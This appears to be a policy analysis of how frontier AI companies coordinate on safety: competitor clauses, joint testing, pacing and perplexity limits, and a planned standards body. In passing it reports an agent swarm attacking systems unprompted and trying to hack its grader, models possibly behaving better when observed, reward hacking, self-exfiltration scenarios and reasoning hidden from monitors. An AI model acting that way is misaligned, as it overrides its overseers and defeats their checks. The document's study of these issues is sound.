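In the July edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. That same month, another nonprofit, SaferAI, rated the companies' risk management, giving Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The grades don't closely track who signed at Seoul. DeepSeek never signed, yet by December it had the same grade as xAI and Meta, which did sign. All the graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company with good practices would look worse than it is.

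In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out the danger. Anthropic's public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) gives a milder account of the company's first year, listing several lapses, including a set of evaluations that finished three days late. Anthropic responded to that delay by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

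Since 2025, some publication has been mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice both ask for such documents, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets them. These rules may make it easier to compare rivals, which the competitor clauses discussed below depend on, but complying with the rules is not coordination.

### Frameworks written for one company at a time

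Each framework sets out what a company will do when its own model crosses a risk threshold. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, published in March 2026, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that the frameworks leave out what happens when prevention fails. He thinks they have good internal triggers and specify who decides and what the company must document. But they sort dangers into separate categories, and some plausible emergencies fit none of them. In one of his examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. In another, a cyberattack spreads until it disables the safety systems of biology laboratories.

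In either case, the companies would be learning during the crisis how their rivals reason. One developer might shut down its service and expect the others to do the same, while another waited for a government to ask. Mengesha points to experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophic threshold. When they didn't know exactly where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes. AI developers are in a worse position because they disagree about both where the danger begins and what others will do.

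His remedy is a registry run by a public authority. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan for a given scenario, stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. Reviewers could spot incompatible plans before an emergency. A company might post a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act on its own declared trigger. The bond would establish what a company loses by leaving, which neither the Seoul commitments nor the Forum does.

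Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they don't intend to carry out, and that regulated firms might capture the process and narrow the list of scenarios. The more basic difficulty is that safety coordination benefits everyone but burdens the firms that slow down, so most firms would prefer that someone else went first. He thinks the registry could still start small, with a few willing companies or a single country. That seems right for emergencies, since even two companies benefit from knowing each other's plans. It is less persuasive for restraint in normal times, because two careful companies gain little if a third ignores them.

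### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several developers have written provisions for a careless third company into their frameworks. The earliest, in Anthropic's 2023 policy, envisaged loosening the company's restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the broader provision in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

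OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has the most detailed clause, which applies when another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release. It may then relax its own requirements in that area, but only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announces it publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and provide evidence of this.

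The clause is stricter than it might have been, but the same document also lets rivals' conduct affect releases without a formal adjustment. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, they consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The requirement to announce an adjustment would not apply, even if a rival's carelessness had affected the decision. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but complained that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

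The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend some safeguards to the whole industry, on the grounds that they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. Google's own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt them too, whereas OpenAI starts from a fixed requirement and lists the conditions for lowering it.

Anthropic moved toward Google's approach when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The 2025 version had opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 as of July) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Some measures in the second group used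 to be unilateral commitments, as GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The policy contains new promises that depend on competitors. Most apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The first three rows below come from the policy's appendix, and the fourth is a case the appendix doesn't address.

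| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
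| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

Race models are mostly about the fourth situation, which may also be the most likely. The word "every" makes the promise in the second row fragile, since a single reckless developer would be enough to cancel it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that is a statement about its judgment, and an outsider couldn't hold it to that.

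The policy imposes a weaker obligation than OpenAI's, but it has stronger procedures for checking the argument that others are doing worse. If the company uses that argument to justify going ahead while the risk from the industry is high, its report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive.

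### Do the clauses protect careful companies or lower the standard?

The case for competitor clauses is that they reduce what Askell and colleagues call exposure, which here is the penalty for being careful alone. A company that can relax its safeguards if a rival undercuts it has less to fear from adopting strict ones today. Without that option, it might choose weaker rules from the start, or keep the strict ones until they became too burdensome and then drop them quietly. A clause that requires a public announcement at least makes the retreat visible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves only while their rival does, which shows how a conditional promise can hold where an unconditional one would not.

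The opposing view is that these clauses let the least careful developer set the level of safeguards for everyone. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 8, 8 and 2 out of 10. A rule like OpenAI's lets each careful company drop to any level above 2 if it judges that overall risk won't rise much, and the two have no agreement to stop at 6. The threat that they will relax their safeguards also gives the third company little reason to improve, since it never shared their preference for slowing down.

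The argument that one more careless company adds little risk is much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model may gain little from a second. But a model that might escape its developer's control is a separate danger at each company. If each poorly guarded model independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, one would create a 5 percent risk, and three would create a risk of about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). OpenAI's clause treats biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement the same way, although the argument fits biological and chemical weapons far better than AI self-improvement.

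OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision about whether a rival's conduct justifies a change, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It also has limited evidence, since the three categories in the Forum's agreement cover threats and weaknesses but not how well each member protects its own models. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could preserve the protection that a competitor clause gives a careful company while making the clause harder to invoke on a pretext.

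The record so far supports the pessimists more. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It replaced its unconditional commitments anyway because it expected that situation to come. A clause that requires proof of a rival's carelessness offers little protection if a company will act on the expectation alone. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its research automation thresholds. That doesn't prove that the approaching threshold caused the change, but strict promises become harder to keep as a company nears such a threshold.

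Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, in a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026). Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company without a binding promise may still choose restraint, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Frameworks evidently influence what companies disclose, but it is harder to know what companies would do if a disclosure meant losing the lead.

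### Rivals testing each other's models

An AI company could learn how careful a rival is by testing its models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their results together on August 27. Each gave the other API access, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and behavior that could undermine human oversight. It found that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying because they cooperated more readily with simulated requests for help with tasks such as drug synthesis and bioweapons. Every model except o3, including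 Anthropic's, had some problem with flattery.

OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 follow a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, resist jailbreaks, invent facts, and scheme. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. In the test for invented facts, they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models refused far less often but got more answers wrong, so the comparison depends on how one weighs refusals against mistakes.

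Both companies published unflattering results about themselves. But each had designed its tests while working on its own models, and a test can be harder for a model whose behavior the test's designers don't know. The results also came out after OpenAI had released GPT-5, so they covered models the company was already replacing.

The exercise couldn't have settled whether a competitor clause applied. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's safeguards, including the filters and monitoring around a model, and the two companies had deliberately switched some of those off. A test of whether the clause applied would leave the safeguards on and have people try to get past them. It would probably also need an outside organization, because a company that declared its rival's safeguards inadequate would be giving itself permission to weaken its own.

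Neither company was obliged to repeat the tests, and their access to each other's models depended on commercial relations. In early August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

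## Proposals for companies to slow down together

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models without delaying anything they planned to sell. An agreement to slow down is much more demanding because each company has to hold back its own research and rely on its competitors to do the same. Researchers described such an agreement in 2023, and by late 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed one.

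### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that a failed safety test at one company should stop work at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
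4. The developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

The safety frameworks that developers have published since 2023 cover most of this for individual companies, but they leave out notifying rivals and having them pause too. The company whose model fails first is probably ahead, so if it tested honestly and paused alone, it would give up its lead. It would lose less if its rivals also had to stop related work.

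Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a company pause:

| Version | What makes a company pause |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure |
| Agreement | A collective commitment by the developers to pause under set conditions |
| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor tests every participant's models, and the participants have agreed to pause if any model fails |
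| Legal requirement | A law that obliges developers to run the tests and to pause |

They acknowledge practical and legal obstacles, above all the risk of breaking antitrust law. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the legal version removes that risk because companies do not violate antitrust law by pausing to comply with a law.

The scheme depends on the tests. A company that tests lightly will find fewer dangerous capabilities, so in the voluntary version the most careless participant would trigger the fewest pauses. A mutual auditor that gives every company the same tests would remove that advantage. But an auditor can only fail a model that already exists, and by then the developer may be using it to build the next one.

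### Amodei's argument for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow the research itself, whether or not a model has failed a test. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, relies on four premises.

The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. METR researchers gave this some support in November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check.

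Amodei also argues that current AI systems misbehave in ways that would be catastrophic if they were more capable. His main example is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. No one was hurt. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, though Anthropic and other companies have had milder incidents of the same kind.

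Amodei's argument also assumes that researchers can now make good use of extra time. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were not good enough at deceiving or acting on their own to be worth studying for those faults. Current models are, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This assumption is probably the crux of the essay, because a delay that produced no new safety methods would only postpone the danger.

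Finally, Amodei argues that companies can take this time without losing their commercial position, or the United States its lead, if they coordinate. The essay proposes three measures, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Banks already have supervisors who work on their premises.
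- **Coordination within democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators at once and has since begun working with them. The other measures depend on people Amodei doesn't control.

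### Endorsements and releases

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within days that the industry should pace the frontier, and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would not slow the internal progress that most worries Amodei. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

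Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. These dates are weak evidence of hypocrisy, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before September 12, and pacing, as Amodei defines it, doesn't mean stopping releases.

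Anthropic's unreleased models are a better test of whether the company slowed down. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic released in December, its best internal model scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on the company's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That 4.5-point rise in about two months is close to the 4.7-point rise from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August. The index therefore shows no slowdown by November, though Anthropic may have started training the November model before the essay appeared.

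*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) followed the September proposal with steps that Anthropic would take on its own. The company will postpone its next training run by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The essay sets out principles for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. In Alaga and Schuett's terms, Amodei moved from an agreement toward a legal requirement.

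Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when training begins, so the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. This suggests the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but also that part of the November announcement was not new.

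### Who would gain from a slowdown

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, thinks responsibility lies with each company. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reported that Huang said in September that a laboratory that feels it has lost control can slow down or stop on its own, without waiting for the government. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reported that he told CBS the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but also that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. Nvidia profits from data center construction, so Huang has an interest in speed, as Amodei may have in a slowdown.

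Companies do sometimes pause alone, as OpenAI did in September when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone can't slow its rivals. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one company slows down, the others also slow, but by less. A common rule would slow them much more. With the paper's chosen numbers, three racing companies get through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69.

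President Trump objects that a slowdown would help China. Amodei partly accepts this, writing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months, much less than the one or two years Amodei would like for alignment research. If American companies fell a year behind their current path and Chinese companies stayed on theirs, the Chinese companies would end up about half a year ahead.

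However, the assumption that Chinese companies would keep their pace is doubtful, because they learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Even a lead of 13 or 14 months would only cover the lower end of what Amodei wants, so American companies probably can't gain all the time he wants unless China slows down too.

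In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for the United States to be comfortable slowing down. People in Washington told Qian that the country should get further ahead first, but nobody could say how far. Without a specific target, a company or a government can always put off slowing down.

Pacing could also protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself. The legislation Amodei now supports partly answers that question, since Congress would set the rules.

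Whether leading companies gain from a shared limit depends on the kind of limit. If company A is a year ahead of company B and both must advance at half speed, A stays ahead. If both must instead stop at the same ceiling on capability, A reaches it first and waits while B catches up. The leader therefore loses the most under a ceiling. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the greatest risks when they are nearly level and know one another's capabilities, so lifting a ceiling could set off a more dangerous race than the one the ceiling stopped.

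### Perplexity as a yardstick

In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how it would work in practice. On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Their preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations.

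Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose that two models read the same four tokens and had given these probabilities to the ones that actually appeared:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
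| Model A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 2.38 |

The natural logarithms of model A's probabilities are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −2.08. Their average is −1.21, and reversing the sign gives the log-perplexity, also called loss. Raising e to that number gives a perplexity of 3.36, so model A's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 3.36 equally likely tokens. Model B predicts better and has a lower perplexity.

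Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the correct token rose from about 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76.

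Pachocki favors perplexity as the measure because new abilities have emerged as it fell, though nobody could predict which would appear at which score. Perplexity has also stayed informative for years, whereas ordinary benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased November model has already reached 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another improvement of about the same size would bring OpenAI close to 0.70.

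Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. Reuters noted that the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

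### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most obvious is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, and this can make it much more capable without changing its loss. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

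| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Pachocki had listed this weakness too, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Nor can one limit apply to both companies in the table. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so Claude's much lower numbers don't mean that it predicts text better.

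Kaplan's second objection is that a company can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Companies usually have a reason to exaggerate their benchmark results, but a ceiling gives them a reason to seem weaker than they are. Suppose that loss may not fall below 0.70 and a new model is heading for 0.69. Its developer could add a second training objective or change how the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, falls at the end of pretraining, and the model might finish at 0.71. Reinforcement learning could still bring it to the same final ability, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose nothing. To look weaker on an index of finished models, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Loss could also rise without any intent to cheat, since a limit on loss removes much of the reason to keep it low.

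The remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. The company's larger models did better than its smaller ones in its automated tests for misalignment, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better).

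Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under observation. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too. The two companies therefore disagree about which stage of training makes AI harder to control, which would affect where they set any limit.

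Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination is harder to game but also harder to turn into a rule, because companies need to agree in advance which measure to follow if, for example, the index rises while the monitoring tests improve.

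### A limit that rivals can check

As in the race models, conditional promises to slow down work only if rivals can observe one another, and no rival can see the loss of a model that exists only inside a company. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company measured its own scores on a held-out snapshot of its private code, so they don't solve this problem for other laboratories.

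A shared test text would make comparison easier. Test writers normally keep such texts secret so that developers can't train on them, but under a ceiling, training on the text would bring a developer to the limit sooner. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the testers would also need a common unit, such as loss per character. Checking the result is harder, because someone would have to run the test on the unfinished model and inspect the training settings for signs that the developer had made the score worse on purpose. An embedded evaluator could do this without exposing trade secrets to a rival, so Amodei's first measure may be a condition for the others.

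Computing power seems easier to check, because it takes chips and electricity that an inspector can count. California's and New York's AI laws already use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. But Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that to train, in many cases far less, so a cap at that level would not have affected them. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

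In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting the total computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research. Anthropic's 14-day rule has the same problem of definition, since it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

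Even a limit that everyone could measure would need a consequence for crossing it. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify one, so a company that caught a rival exceeding the limit could complain publicly or cross the limit itself.

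## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A shared limit on AI development needs an organization that can define the limit, detect violations and impose consequences for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might one day do parts of this job. The original idea was a self-regulatory organization (an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members) supervised by the US government. The three companies now plan to go ahead without that supervision, but the body they are copying gets most of its power from the government.

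### From Hassabis's essay to a plan by three companies

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States establish a standards body for the most capable models, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time. The scheme has four steps:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that passes them counts as frontier-class.
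2. The developer shares such a model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis says the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Without a slowdown, the scheme would do little about the internal progress that worries Amodei, because a developer could use a model internally for months before the 30 days began.

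Developers had a recent reason to prefer a predictable 30-day review to an open-ended freeze. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

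Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the heads of two smaller technology companies, Block and Box, supported the proposal. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said it was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly, which suggests that some supporters saw it as a substitute for regulation. Amodei wanted to go further and, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), favored a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day.

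The Trump administration considered a version of the proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, but a draft executive order did not win enough internal support. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) noted in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Accounts of their conversation differ. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* cites a White House official who told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the proposal, and another person who said that he asked only for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach.

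Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September 12 essay on pacing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) to build voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support". OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information reported that the companies planned to do this without government oversight.

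Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarizes the reported design, which differs from the July proposal in several ways:

| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | The companies' reported plan (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Yes | No |
| Participation | Voluntary, then a condition of access to the US market | Voluntary, with three companies planning it |
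| Testing | The body develops tests and works with government laboratories to run some of them | The body sets standards for testing and incident reports, and certifies outside auditors |
| Penalty for refusing | Eventually, no US release | Not stated |

In early December 2026 the Authority was still a plan. The companies have said they intend to build standards together, but the Authority's name, functions and launch date (the end of 2026 or early 2027) come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The companies have not published a charter, a list of members or any rules, so the Authority cannot yet require anything, even of its founders.

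The planned authority is separate from the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies already belong, and from the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI supports. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation is meant to create a shared technical language so that institutions in different countries can trust one another's work.

### What gives FINRA its power

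The model for both versions is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and licenses the people who work for them. Members' fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

FINRA membership is compulsory in practice. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one available to most of them, so a broker that dislikes a ruling can't resign and keep trading. An AI company could leave a voluntary body and stay in business, unless it had agreed in advance to terms that deter resignation, such as giving a year's notice or forfeiting a bond.

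The bond would have to be large. It deters a company only if the amount multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company gains by cheating. If releasing a model without the required tests were worth $300 million and the chance of being caught were 60 percent, the bond would have to exceed $500 million. Few companies would post that much before seeing how the body behaved, though the founders could start with smaller bonds and raise them.

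Setting fines at the right level is hard even for FINRA, which has compulsory membership and a federal supervisor. Its largest penalty, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was a $57 million fine plus about $13 million in compensation for customers, at a company with revenue of about $1.8 billion that year. A former FINRA enforcement chief, quoted by Kahn, thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also reports a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labeled no high-risk brokers as restricted in the first year it had the power to do so, although the firm thought at least 13 qualified.

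The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment. The law also forbids FINRA rules that burden competition without good reason, so a small broker can object to a rule before the SEC, which doesn't depend on large brokers for its income. The Standards Authority could also publish its drafts and invite comments. But people outside the industry would have a veto only if the founders wrote one into the charter, which the founders could presumably amend.

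FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business, which is why a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that a private body could hold so much power without government supervision. A purely voluntary body would avoid that problem because an expelled company would lose only its membership, but for the same reason few companies would fear expulsion.

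The Authority could acquire some of these powers without a law if others made membership valuable. For example, a government department might buy only from members, or cloud providers might sell large amounts of computing power only to them. Companies that signed the White House's separate AI accord, discussed in the next section, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies wanted auditors with a recognized certificate, the Authority's decision to grant or withhold one would affect which auditors they hired.

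### Who could supervise an AI body

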